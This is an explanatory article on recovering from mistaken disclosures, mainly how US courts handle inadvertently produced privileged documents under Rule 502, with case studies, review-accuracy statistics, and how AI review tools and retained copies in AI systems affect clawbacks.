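# Recovering from mistaken disclosures in AI deployment, and the leaks that cannot be undone

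## What counts as recovering from a mistaken disclosure?

A mistaken disclosure happens when information, a file or a capability reaches someone who should not have it, without its holder intending that. For example, a hospital sends a record to the wrong patient, or a programmer publishes a password along with some code. Holders try to prevent such mistakes before they cause harm (*ex ante*) through testing and review, and deal with the rest afterwards (*ex post*) through recovery, compensation and liability. Many organisations rely heavily on ex post measures. They expect some mistakes to get through and assume that somebody can correct them, which is sometimes true.

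Lawsuits provide a well-documented example. In American civil litigation, each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute, except those protected by privilege, the legal right to keep certain lawyer-client material out of a case. Suppose a company hands over 500,000 documents and accidentally includes an email in which its lawyer advises the chief executive to settle for anything up to $10 million. A paralegal notices the mistake three weeks later.

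The company can still put much of this right. It can demand the email back, and the opponent's lawyers can delete their copies. A court can bar them from using the email and rule that the company has not waived (lost) its privilege; US federal courts do this mainly under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. But the opposing lawyer who read the email knows the number, and she is unlikely to settle for six million now. Keeling, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues, litigators and data consultants who measured how well searches find privileged documents, point out that an opponent cannot "unlearn" what it has read, even where it may not openly use it.

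### Restoration, containment and compensation

Restoration means returning to the state before the mistake, with no one keeping a benefit from it. If the paralegal had noticed within ten minutes and the other side had deleted the file unopened, the company would have had restoration, or something very close to it. Containment limits further spread or use after a disclosure that the holder cannot fully reverse. The lawyer has read the email, but a court order keeps her from quoting it at trial or passing it to other people who are suing the same company. Compensation means paying for or offsetting a loss that remains. Here it would be hard to calculate because someone would have to estimate what the case would have settled for if the email had never gone out.

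One incident may allow one of these kinds of recovery and rule out another. A company that discovers a leaked password can cancel it and issue a new one, which fully restores its control of the account, but an intruder will still have any files copied in the meantime. A patient whose diagnosis has reached her employer can receive money, but the employer will still know the diagnosis. A harm is irreversible when no available action can restore what was lost, contain the harm or adequately compensate for it. People can disagree about which actions are available and what compensation is adequate, and the available actions can change within hours of the mistake.

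Losing control of a copy is different from being harmed by it. The settlement email might sit unread among half a million documents until the case ends, and the company would suffer no harm. Or the opponent might read it before returning it and deleting every duplicate, which would leave the company's bargaining position damaged even though it had its copy back. Counting returned files is easy, but it can badly overstate how much the holder has recovered.

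Recovery depends heavily on detection time, the interval between a mistake and its discovery by someone able to act. Mistakes that reviewers miss are hard to detect quickly. If a company sent an email because its reviewers had passed it as safe, the company has no record that the email is a problem, and the opponent may well be the first to recognise it.

The distinction between a copy and its use matters for AI too. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send requests, so the developer can replace the model or cut off a customer. If someone has a copy of the weights on their own machine, the developer has no comparable way to replace that copy or stop its use.

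### Why some mistakes always get through

Take the 500,000 documents again, and suppose that 8% of them are privileged and that reviewers catch 99% of those. These are round numbers for illustration. The company then has 40,000 privileged documents, its reviewers hold back 39,600, and 400 go to the opponent. In general the number that escapes is

*documents × share privileged × (1 − share caught)*

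and with a large first term the last one has to be tiny before the product gets anywhere near zero. If each document carried the same independent risk, the reviewers could afford to miss only about one privileged document in 58,000 to have an even chance of missing none. The company could check a random sample and estimate that about 400 had escaped. The sample would not tell it which 400.

The company owes its opponent the relevant documents that are not privileged, so reviewers cannot avoid slips by withholding everything. Two measures therefore matter. *Recall* is the share of the privileged documents that a review finds, and *precision* is the share of the documents it flags that are privileged. Raising recall usually lowers precision, and lawyers then have to read through the false alarms.

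### How well reviewers find privileged documents

The assumed 99% is generous by the standard of keyword searching, long the usual way to select documents for a privilege check. Keeling and colleagues ran each legal team's own search terms (names of lawyers, email addresses of law firms, words such as "attorney") on the documents from three real legal matters in which lawyers had already coded every document.

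| Matter | Documents | Privileged | Recall | Precision | Privileged documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360,531 | 46,756 (13.0%) | 93.8% | 22.7% | 2,909 |
| B | 397,289 | 14,326 (3.6%) | 94.7% | 3.7% | 755 |
| C | 8,715,165 | 536,788 (6.2%) | 94.7% | 20.4% | 28,239 |

The last column counts the documents that would have leaked if the keyword list had been the only filter, not actual leaks. In matter B, the list did barely better than picking documents at random. It flagged 368,506 documents, nearly the whole collection, and 96% of them were false alarms.

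Software that learns from examples can close part of the gap. In *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms*, Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model on documents that lawyers had coded and applied it to a collection with the same totals as matter C. The model found 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the keywords, but lawyers had to read 89,687 more documents. By subtraction, both methods missed about 17,000 privileged documents. The results call for some caution because several of the researchers worked at Ankura, a consulting firm that builds such models for clients, although they did report that keywords were more precise than the model.

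The same authors describe another matter in which the keyword list left out one law firm's name. As a result, more than a hundred privileged documents passed the search, and a model found them before they went out. A single oversight can expose a company's whole correspondence with one adviser. Because such errors cluster, the even-chance figure of one in 58,000 is only a rough guide.

All these percentages treat the lawyers' earlier coding as the truth, but lawyers disagree about privilege. In *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2018) had two senior litigators judge emails, with their attachments, from Enron, the failed energy company. One marked 26 of these email families as privileged and the other marked 27, with only 15 in common. This was partly because one lawyer left some families undecided and the other did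 not reach them all. But they also disagreed on 12 of the 89 families where both gave a definite answer. On those families, a reviewer who copied one lawyer perfectly would have scored a recall of 75% or 68% against the other, depending on whose answers counted as correct. The sample is tiny, but it is unclear what "99% caught" would mean for documents on which two experienced litigators cannot agree.

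Newer language models have not yet settled the matter. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a post by a US law firm, reports that software has done less well on privilege than on relevance, and that many lawyers still review documents one by one. Mondaq's *Generative AI for Privilege Review*, a reprint of the post, describes its author's trial of a privilege tool from the software company Relativity, which markets the tool as favoring recall over precision. The author found that the tool made a usefully broad first pass, but that people still had to check the results.

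Adding more AI checkers does not automatically help either. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) had language models classify single sentences under a different privilege, the one that lets US agencies withhold records of their internal deliberations. Replacing one AI agent with several wrongly switched 476 sentences from protected to unprotected and correctly switched only 129 from unprotected to protected.

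### How well reviewers find relevant documents

Researchers have studied relevance far more than privilege, and vendors often quote relevance figures in a way that invites readers to apply them to privilege. A reviewer who misses a relevant document deprives the opponent of evidence, while one who misses a privileged document reveals the client's secrets. *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, reports that US courts generally accept a recall of 70 to 85% for relevance. Gronvall and colleagues report that lawyers are reluctant to accept anything short of 100% for privilege.

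Relevance studies are still useful for what they reveal about people. Keeling and colleagues describe an experiment, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, in which legal teams searched 40,000 documents and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but had found only about 20%. Later, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of public tests of search methods, had law students and professional reviewers code documents under the supervision of senior lawyers. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) reports that the senior lawyers were struck by how inconsistent the human coding was, although the exercise had not set out to examine this.

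Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, had an even better view of the problem, because a client had paid seven teams of attorneys to code the same 28,209 documents. All seven agreed on 43% of the email families. Most of that agreement was about what to leave out: they unanimously called only 9% of the families relevant. The share that each team marked relevant ran from 23% to 54%. (The authors worked for Autonomy, which sold review software, and they left privilege out of the analysis because fewer than 1% of the documents carried that label.)

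AI can look very good against that standard. Omrani and colleagues, most of them at Relativity or its partner Redgrave Data, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a live lawsuit in 2024. Contract attorneys found 55% of the relevant documents with 91% precision, while GPT-4 found 96% with 60% precision. Far stronger models have since overtaken GPT-4. These are vendor figures, based on 547 documents coded by senior attorneys who could see both sets of answers. The researchers deliberately left the instructions on privilege out of the prompt.

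A more recent comparison shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity's AI tool had found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004 about the opioid industry, compared with 64% for an older machine-learning process. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that the older process was credited with a document only if junior reviewers had also approved it. Those reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the firm's expert called relevant, so the process could hardly have scored above 66%. The older process did better whether the reviewers' approval was required for both methods (64% to 59.5%) or for neither (97% to 88%). Cormack and Grossman favour review methods that they developed, but their objection doesn't depend on those methods. The estimates are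 also imprecise, because the expert found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000.

Small tests of newer models also leave privilege review unmeasured. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100 Document Responsiveness Test Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* discusses a vendor's trial in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 26 of 27 relevant documents but flagged 58 documents in total. The trial had no documents labelled for privilege, and ComplexDiscovery treats the vendor's advice on using models for privilege review as untested.

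### Better review, more mistakes

Even if review improves, the number of mistakes may rise, because it depends on volume as well as on the error rate. In the keyword study, the list in matter C missed a smaller share of privileged documents than the list in matter A (5.3% against 6.2%), but nearly ten times as many documents.

The same thing happens in the illustration if the company's next case involves five million documents and its reviewers now catch 99.5% of the privileged ones. They have halved their error rate, but 2,000 privileged documents escape, up from 400. To stay at 400, they would have to catch 99.9%. Keeling and colleagues say that stored data doubles roughly every two years. If the documents in lawsuits grew at that pace, reviewers would have to halve their error rate every two years to keep the number of leaks constant.

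The same multiplication applies to an AI service on a larger scale. If it gives a billion answers a day, an error rate of one in a million still produces a thousand bad ones.

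## How do courts let a party take back privileged documents?

Before 2008, an American company that accidentally disclosed one privileged email in a lawsuit could waive privilege over that email and sometimes over everything on the same subject (Federal Bar Association, 2009). In the settlement example, the opponent might then have demanded everything else the lawyer had written about settling. Companies therefore had good reason to pay lawyers to check almost everything before it went out.

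Some litigants signed clawback agreements, in which each side promised to return privileged documents that the other side sent by mistake. But these agreements bound only the parties who signed them, so a second plaintiff suing the same company could argue that the first disclosure had ended the privilege.

Congress adopted Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2008 to deal with both problems. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, reports in its guidance *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* (2021) that litigants had complained widely that the cost of protecting privilege was "prohibitive". The rule's drafters wanted parties to know in advance how much protection they would have, so they could plan a cheaper review.

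### What Rule 502 protects

The rule covers lawyer-client privilege and work-product protection, which applies to material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. The University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* reproduces the current text. Four of the rule's seven parts matter most here.

Part (a) limits how far a waiver spreads. A party that waives privilege over one document loses it over others only if the waiver was intentional, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together. If the company releases the settlement email by accident, it can therefore lose privilege over that email, but not over the rest of its lawyer's advice. A company that deliberately quotes the helpful half of the advice may have to hand over the other half too.

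In the recent case *United States v. Jones*, the government sought emails from a labor union and argued that the union's many limited waivers of privilege added up to a complete one. The federal court in Kansas rejected this theory as contrary to Rule 502 (Michael Berman, 2025, *Does a Subject-Matter Waiver "Snowball" Into a Wholesale Waiver of Privilege*).

Part (b) decides whether an accidental disclosure waives privilege at all. The holder keeps its privilege if it proves three things:

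- the disclosure was inadvertent;
- the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it;
- the holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error.

This is the default when a party discloses something in a federal case or to a federal agency.

Part (d) lets a federal court replace that default by ordering that disclosures connected with the case before it do not waive privilege. The order also holds in every other federal and state proceeding. One party can ask for a non-waiver order over the other's objection, and a judge can issue one without a request. The Sedona Conference gives the example of *Rajala v. McGuire Woods*, where a plaintiff mistakenly handed over privileged documents on a DVD it had not fully reviewed. The defendant argued that the plaintiff had not taken reasonable steps. The court held that, because a non-waiver order was in place, the plaintiff did not have to show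 that it had.

Under part (e), a clawback agreement binds only the parties to it unless a court incorporates it into an order. Such an order extends the company's protection from the opponent who signed the agreement to everybody else.

Non-waiver orders apply only to disclosures made after the order, and they do not let a party use its own privileged documents and then reclaim them. In one case that The Sedona Conference cites, a company's expert witness relied on emails that the company later called privileged, and the court found that the company had waived the privilege. Even so, the protection is broad enough that Andrew Peck, a retired federal judge, has called these orders a "get out of jail free card" and has said that failing to get one is "akin to malpractice". In 2021 The Sedona Conference still found lawyers surprisingly slow to ask for them.

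### Taking a document back, step by step

Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out how a clawback works in a civil case, whichever part of Rule 502 later decides the outcome. It starts with notice, so in the settlement example the company writes to the other side, identifies the email and explains why it is privileged.

Judges often add their own details. One example is the Western District of Washington's *Order Regarding Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* (2024), which Judge John Chun signed in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit against Amazon. Under the order, a party must try in good faith to give notice within 15 days of deciding that it has produced something privileged. If only part of a document is privileged, the party also sends a new copy with that part blacked out.

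The recipient must then promptly return, sequester or destroy its copies, and must not use or disclose the contents until the parties or the judge have resolved the claim. Sequestering a document means setting it aside so that nobody uses it, which does not always require removing every copy. Under Chun's order, for example, copies on disaster-recovery backups count as sequestered as long as nobody restores them.

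If the recipient has already passed the email to an expert witness or another law firm, it has to take reasonable steps to get the email back. In *United States of America v New York and Presbyterian Hospital*, Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026) applied these duties to recipients that discover the mistake themselves as well as those that receive notice. He also required the party claiming privilege to keep a copy, so the parties can still argue over the document if the recipient has destroyed its own copy.

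If the recipient thinks the privilege claim is wrong, it can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a ruling. This can be awkward, because the recipient has to argue about a document it is not otherwise allowed to use. Some courts think they need to see the document, but the party that wants it back may prefer the judge to decide from the privilege log, a list that describes withheld documents without revealing the advice in them.

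If the court has issued a non-waiver order, the judge can usually go straight to whether the document is privileged. Otherwise, the holder must also prove all three elements of part (b), and even a fast, well-organised clawback can fail if the holder didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

### How Arena Investors lost its privilege

In 2022 the investment firm Arena Investors and its affiliates lent $10 million to Max McDermott to expand two of his real estate companies. Arena later accused him of moving the money into a family trust account and using part of it to pay investors and creditors of another business. It sued him in state court and reported him to federal prosecutors in New York.

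The prosecutors asked Arena for relevant documents that were not privileged. In December 2024, Arena voluntarily gave them 22,279 documents, more than 5,400 of which were privileged. In *United States of America v. Max McDermott*, Judge Arun Subramanian explained on August 10, 2026 how this happened and why Arena could not have the privileged documents back.

Arena had told its outside lawyers to withhold everything privileged and had given them a long list of search terms. The lawyers ran the searches with a specialist vendor. They worried about wrongly withholding ordinary correspondence between Arena and McDermott, which might contain the same terms, so they told the vendor to mark a document as not privileged if it contained both a privileged term and one of seven other terms, such as "McDermott" or the name of one of his lawyers.

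The instruction released the correspondence with McDermott, but also what Arena and its own lawyers had written to each other about McDermott, whom Arena had been fighting in court for over two years. About 1,900 of the released documents were communications with the outside lawyers who were conducting the privilege review. Subramanian wrote that they had not taken the basic precaution of limiting the search to the address fields of emails.

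A sample should have caught the problem. One of Arena's lawyers asked the vendor for 50 of the documents marked as not privileged, for a quick check, but Arena never produced a statement from that lawyer that the check took place. McDermott's expert was Maura Grossman, who wrote the 2026 comparison of review methods with Gordon Cormack. She said that a reasonable sample would have been about 2,400 documents, nearly 600 of them privileged, and that even 50 documents should have included about 12. If 24% of a collection is privileged, the chance that 50 randomly chosen documents include none is about one in a million.

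Nobody at Arena knew about the disclosure for more than a year. Prosecutors indicted McDermott in September 2025 and gave him the documents, as criminal procedure requires. He then wanted to use eleven of them in a separate civil case. The government told Arena on February 9, 2026, and Arena claimed privilege over nine of the eleven. Arena sent the government a clawback letter within 24 hours and identified the full set of more than 5,400 documents within three weeks.

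Arena had acted quickly once it knew about the mistake, and nobody disputed that the documents would ordinarily be privileged. Under the older approach, courts weighed several factors, including the precautions, the speed of the response and general fairness, so a strong showing on one could make up for a weak showing on another. Subramanian held that Rule 502(b) instead makes each element a separate requirement. Because Arena had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure, he did not need to decide whether it had responded promptly.

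Arena pointed out that it had hired lawyers, supplied search terms, run privilege searches and sent a cover letter stating that accidental disclosure did not waive privilege. The judge accepted that each step was reasonable, but read the rule as requiring steps that are "reasonable in the aggregate". He compared Arena to a skydiver who puts on a helmet, checks the weather and completes the training, but never makes sure there is a parachute in the pack.

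Other facts counted against Arena. It had no deadline and no obligation to produce anything, and the documents involved senior executives, which would ordinarily call for a closer check. It also could not blame the people it had hired, since a lawyer's negligence can forfeit the client's privilege. Steptoe, a law firm that summarised the ruling, suggests that the instruction might have been sensible as an intermediate step, to set documents aside for further review, but Arena's lawyers treated its results as final.

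The judge agreed with Arena that some errors are practically unavoidable in a large production. He focused on the share of released documents that were privileged. Arena wanted to measure its mistakes as a share of all the documents it had collected, which would have lowered the figure to 2.42%. According to Grossman, the share among released documents is typically well below 1% when lawyers sample properly. In the earlier example, where 400 privileged documents are mistakenly released from a collection of 500,000, that share would be under 0.1%.

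That would probably help the company but would not guarantee success. Subramanian cited a 2000 case in which a court found waiver after a party released about 200 privileged documents out of 70,000, or 0.3%. He treated such ratios as a sign of how careful a party had been, but set no threshold.

A non-waiver order would probably have protected Arena's privilege, but the firm seems to have had no way to get one in time. A federal court can issue these orders only for disclosures connected with a case before it, and the prosecution of McDermott began nine months after Arena handed over the documents. Arena's cover letter did not have the same effect as an order.

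### When care stops mattering

In April 2025, in *De Coster v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), Judge Chun of the Western District of Washington refused to let Amazon take back three documents in a group of antitrust class actions. In September, in *FTC v. Amazon*, he let the company take back documents that it had released in much the same way.

Amazon had withheld the three *De Coster* documents as privileged. After the plaintiffs challenged its privilege claims, over 200 lawyers took part in Amazon's second review of the withheld documents. During the review, Amazon released two of the three documents in full and the third with parts blacked out. The plaintiffs cited them in an important motion, and Amazon asked for them back within about a week. Its discovery counsel, Robert Keeling, a co-author of the keyword study, said the releases were inadvertent.

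Two court-approved documents in the case treated privilege differently. A 2023 protocol on electronic documents contained a broad non-waiver clause, while a 2024 protective order covered "inadvertently produced" material and invoked Rule 502(b). Chun found that the later, more specific order governed documents Amazon had already reviewed for privilege, so Amazon had to satisfy Rule 502(b).

Amazon failed on the first element. It had told the court that its lawyers had individually re-reviewed the documents, sometimes after many meetings, and Chun concluded that it had released these three intentionally. He held that a party that regrets a judgment call cannot later describe it as an accident. Amazon's extensive review made its error look deliberate, whereas Arena failed part (b) because it had checked too little.

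Gibson Dunn's *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents* (2025) criticises the decision for treating human error in coding a document as an intentional release. Three mistakes are very few among the almost 14 million documents Amazon had produced in these cases. The criticism has some force, because a reviewer who misreads an email also "decides" to release it. But Chun also ruled as he did because Amazon had not explained how any of the three mistakes happened. A privilege holder with a record of what went wrong might do better, even before the same judge.

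The order in the FTC case was much broader. It covered documents that a party produced "whether inadvertent or otherwise", and it expressly excluded Rule 502(b). eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025) reports that the FTC and its co-plaintiffs accused Amazon of deliberately releasing some documents after a second review, then wanting them back because it disliked the resulting testimony. Amazon described the releases as "conscious but mistaken". Chun held that the order gave Amazon a "free hand", so it did not matter how careful Amazon had been or even whether it had meant to release the documents. It might have mattered if Amazon had used the documents itself, for example in a court filing, but the plaintiffs did not say that it had.

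He also let Amazon recover two documents that the plaintiffs had used to question witnesses. Amazon had formally objected within three and a half hours, before the depositions ended.

But Amazon could not take back documents it had given the FTC during the investigation before the lawsuit. The parties had agreed to treat these as produced in the lawsuit "as a matter of convenience", but Chun did not think this made the non-waiver order retroactive. Rule 502(b) therefore applied, and Amazon had not claimed that those disclosures were inadvertent. In Exterro's *Amazon Wins Broad Privilege Protection Under Its ESI Order*, Peck advises lawyers, at least on the US West Coast, to state in their orders that Rule 502(b) does not apply. The Sedona Conference considers such wording legally unnecessary but includes it in its model order because a minority of courts require it.

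Amazon asked a federal appeals court to overturn the *De Coster* ruling. In his reply, published as the Western District of Washington's *De Coster v. Amazon.com Inc* (2025), Judge Chun pointed out that Amazon had jointly proposed a protective order with non-waiver wording in the FTC case, then agreed to different wording in *De Coster* about five and a half months later. He also quoted another judge, who blamed such disputes on "poorly drafted claw back agreements".

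The insurance dispute *Mt. Hawley v. Felman* is an older example of poor drafting. Felman Production, a West Virginia manufacturer, claimed $39 million from its insurers for lost business. It gave them more than a million pages of electronic documents, including a May 2008 email to its lawyer. According to the insurers, Felman asked in that email whether it should get customers to backdate contracts to support the claim.

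The insurers had thirty lawyers reading Felman's documents. The lawyers found the email in March 2010 and within a week attached it to a motion accusing Felman of fraud. They said they were filing it under seal but did not, and the email became part of the public record. Felman learned of its mistake from the motion and asked for the email back four days later.

Felman and the insurers had a clawback agreement, but lawyers at Paul, Weiss, writing in 2010, identified two gaps in it. The parties had not agreed that an accidental disclosure would leave privilege intact, and they had never turned the agreement into a court order. Felman therefore had to prove that it had been careful. The magistrate judge, Mary Stanley, accepted that the disclosure was accidental and that Felman had responded properly, but found its precautions unreasonable. In *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers*,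 Judge Robert Chambers (2010) upheld her decision and added that no binding rule had required the insurers to warn Felman before they used the email.

The decision against Felman was harsher than the one against Arena. Felman's lawyers had tested their search terms and read the documents the searches found. Felman disclosed most of the 377 privileged documents it wanted back because a widely used database program had built an incomplete index, for reasons nobody could explain. Stanley mainly criticized the lawyers for not checking a sample of the documents before sending them. Paul, Weiss doubted that a sample would have revealed the fault, since the 377 were among at least 443,000 documents. But a random sample of about 800, a small number to read in a $39 million case, would have had an even chance of including at least one of them.

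Felman learned of its mistake because the other side used the email. Arena, and Amazon in *De Coster*, found out in a similar way. Rule 502 does not require a party to search for mistakes after handing over documents, but the party must follow up on obvious signs of one. When the opponent's lawyers notice first, they may have already built an argument around the document.

### Reasonable care when AI does the reviewing

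Software has long been part of a reasonable privilege review. Under the official note to Rule 502, a party's use of advanced screening software can support its claim that it took reasonable steps. Generative AI complicates this because it can decide whether a document is privileged, while older tools were mostly used to select documents for a lawyer to read.

One of the first rulings on AI document review is *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, from June 30, 2026. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues report in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that LinkedIn narrowed its documents with 25 search terms, then let Relativity's AI tool make the final relevance decisions. Lawyers checked samples of the results.

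The plaintiffs did not object to the use of AI itself, but they asked the court to forbid the search terms and to make LinkedIn disclose its quality-control figures, including an estimate of how many relevant documents the AI had missed. The federal court in Northern California refused both requests. It would not permit an audit unless the plaintiffs first identified a specific deficiency in what they had received. LinkedIn had described its sampling in general terms, which was enough under the parties' existing agreement on electronic documents.

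Courts do not all rule the same way. Two days later, in *FTC v. Uber*, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when training an older kind of software.

The court's deference to LinkedIn in *Schulte*, a dispute about relevance, is unlikely to carry over to privilege. The opponent in a relevance dispute has to show that something is wrong with the review, whereas a privilege holder relying on Rule 502(b) has to prove that it was careful. The Sedona Conference notes that courts are usually reluctant to examine how a party conducted its review, but have to do so when that party wants a document back. If LinkedIn's tool had let a privileged email through and there was no non-waiver order, LinkedIn would very likely have had to disclose its sampling results.

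The same company might also have to explain its prompts, the written instructions that its lawyers gave the AI. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as protected work product, and warn that a sworn statement about them could lead to an argument that the party has waived that protection. Arena's whole case depended on the wording of one instruction to a vendor. A court deciding whether an AI review was reasonable may well want to read the prompt, so a company could have to disclose a protected prompt to recover a privileged document.

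The AI privilege review that Arnold & Porter described in April 2026 suggests what care might involve. It covered roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust case. Before the AI could start, a lawyer spent nearly two weeks sorting every law firm, attorney and outside organisation in the documents into friends, opponents and neutrals. This was necessary because an email from the client to its own lawyer is usually privileged, but the same email copied to an opponent usually is not. The AI then sorted the documents into categories, including a borderline one, and lawyers checked samples of both the documents it marked privileged and those it did not.

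The author estimated a saving of about 75% compared with having contract attorneys read everything, but did not report how many privileged documents the process missed. If the lawyer puts one firm in the wrong group during preparation, the AI may repeat the error across every email involving that firm, much as Arena's vendor applied one bad instruction to thousands of documents.

Courts seem unlikely to treat buying a good tool as sufficient. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), the defendants used about 70 search terms and read every document the terms found, but never sampled the rest. They released 165 privileged documents, and the judge found that they had waived privilege. Judges Stanley in 2010 and Subramanian in 2026 also criticised parties for poor sampling. A company that can produce a sample of a few thousand documents, with a record of who read them and what they found,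 will probably be much better placed than one that can only name its software. With a non-waiver order, it may never have to show anyone the sample, though its lawyers would still have an ethical duty to take reasonable care with their client's secrets.

### What a clawback leaves behind

A successful clawback restores the document's privileged status, and under Rule 502 litigants in other cases cannot treat the disclosure as a waiver. For a company facing twenty similar lawsuits, that protection may matter more than getting the copy back.

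Taking back a privileged email does not erase the opposing lawyer's memory of it. If she let the email guide her choice of witnesses, a judge would find it very hard to prove that she had relied on it, and she might not be sure herself.

Rule 502 allows "quick peek" arrangements, in which a party hands over documents without checking them for privilege and reclaims the privileged ones later. This could avoid the cost of review, but the Sedona Conference reports that lawyers rarely do it, partly because opponents would remember the contents even after returning the documents, and partly because unreviewed documents may also contain trade secrets or personal data.

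In *Felman*, Stanley even counted the permanence of the damage against the company. She called its email "a bell which cannot be unrung" when she explained why the company had lost its privilege.

The US Supreme Court took a more relaxed view in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009). Norman Carpenter, a former shift supervisor, said that the carpet maker Mohawk had fired him after he reported that it was employing undocumented immigrants. The trial judge found that Mohawk had waived its privilege and ordered it to disclose material about its lawyer's interview with Carpenter. Mohawk wanted to appeal before it had to comply.

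The Supreme Court held that Mohawk had no right to an immediate appeal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an appeal after the trial is generally enough to protect the privilege. If the trial judge wrongly ordered disclosure, the appeals court can throw out the judgment and order a new trial that excludes the privileged material and any evidence that came from it.

Mohawk objected that privilege is a right to keep a conversation confidential, and that a new trial cannot make it confidential again. Several federal appeals courts had allowed immediate appeals for this reason. Sotomayor accepted that a disclosure order intrudes on confidentiality, but doubted that clients would speak less openly to their lawyers because they might have to wait to appeal. She also pointed to other routes for exceptional cases, including mandamus, an order from a higher court correcting a lower court's clear error.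 Amazon requested mandamus after losing in *De Coster*.

*Mohawk* concerned a disclosure that a judge had ordered, but a party that loses a clawback dispute faces a similar wait. The objection seems right about the secret itself. A new trial can give the company a fair verdict, which is a substantial remedy when the harm comes from what the jury heard. But this remedy requires a verdict to overturn, and most American civil cases end without a trial. If the company in the earlier example pays more to settle because its opponent has read the email, no appeals court will review the case.

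## Can a document be taken back once an AI system has processed it?

Suppose the opposing lawyer in the settlement example uploads all 500,000 documents to an AI tool and asks how much the company might pay. The tool finds the email about the $10 million limit and quotes it in a memo. When the clawback letter arrives, the lawyer has to return, sequester or destroy the email and any copies. Berman asks in *A.I. Protective Orders Are Becoming Routine* how anyone could do that with a document already in an AI system. The answer depends on what the tool has done with the document.

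### Where copies and traces remain

A typical tool stores the uploaded file and cuts the text into short passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stores the embeddings in a search index. When the lawyer asks a question, the tool finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses them to write its answer, but its weights do not change. The email can enter the weights only if someone later trains a model on the upload or the chat.

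| Trace | Is deletion possible? | Who can verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Yes, though backups may last longer | The user can check the account, but only the provider can check its storage |
| Chat history | Yes, by the user or the provider | As above |
| Provider's logs | Yes, by the provider, unless a court or another legal duty requires it to keep them | The provider, or an auditor with access |
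| Search index and embeddings | Yes, if the system records which entries came from which file | Whoever runs the index, which may be the law firm |
| Summaries, memos and drafts | Yes, once someone finds them | The recipient, by searching its own files |
| Model weights | Not directly; the developer has to retrain the model or try to make it forget | Only someone with access to the model and its training records, and then imperfectly |

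The lawyer could hand back a paper copy and swear that she had no other. With the AI tool, she can delete the file and the chat, but she has to rely on what the provider tells her about the logs. She also has to find the memo and anything her colleagues wrote from it. A search for the email's text may miss a note that says only "they'll go to ten". The law firm Nelson Mullins has published draft wording that tries to deal with derived copies by forbidding users to give public AI tools even summaries or paraphrases of confidential material.

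Deleting the file but keeping its embeddings in the index would leave much of the email recoverable, even though embeddings look meaningless to a person. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into words. It recovered the exact text of 92% of short passages, each about two dozen words long.

Logs can remain after a user deletes a chat. In May 2025, a court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had erased. The requirement to preserve new data ended in September. The court also ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that this was disproportionate, but the district judge upheld the order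 in January 2026.

Some business customers avoid most of this through zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs, though exceptions vary by provider. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the Justice Department, in a memo of December 3, 2026, asked prosecutors to assess whether companies can justify the practice. A company that keeps no logs has less to delete after a clawback, but it may also be unable to show which documents its AI read.

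AI agents make it harder to tell when a recipient has passed a document on. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb in a trademark case, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. Anyone who wants a document back from a litigant like Tillman would have to ask what he uploaded and which folders his software could open.

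### When using a chatbot gives up legal protection

The discussion so far has covered an opponent putting the company's email into an AI tool. People also put their own secrets into AI tools, and in early 2026 federal courts began to decide whether they lose legal protection by doing so.

After learning that he was the target of a federal investigation, Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to produce reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and the government agreed not to read them until the court had ruled on privilege.

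Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that Heppner's chats with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between lawyer and client. They were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said the company used chats for training and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, though he considered this a closer call.

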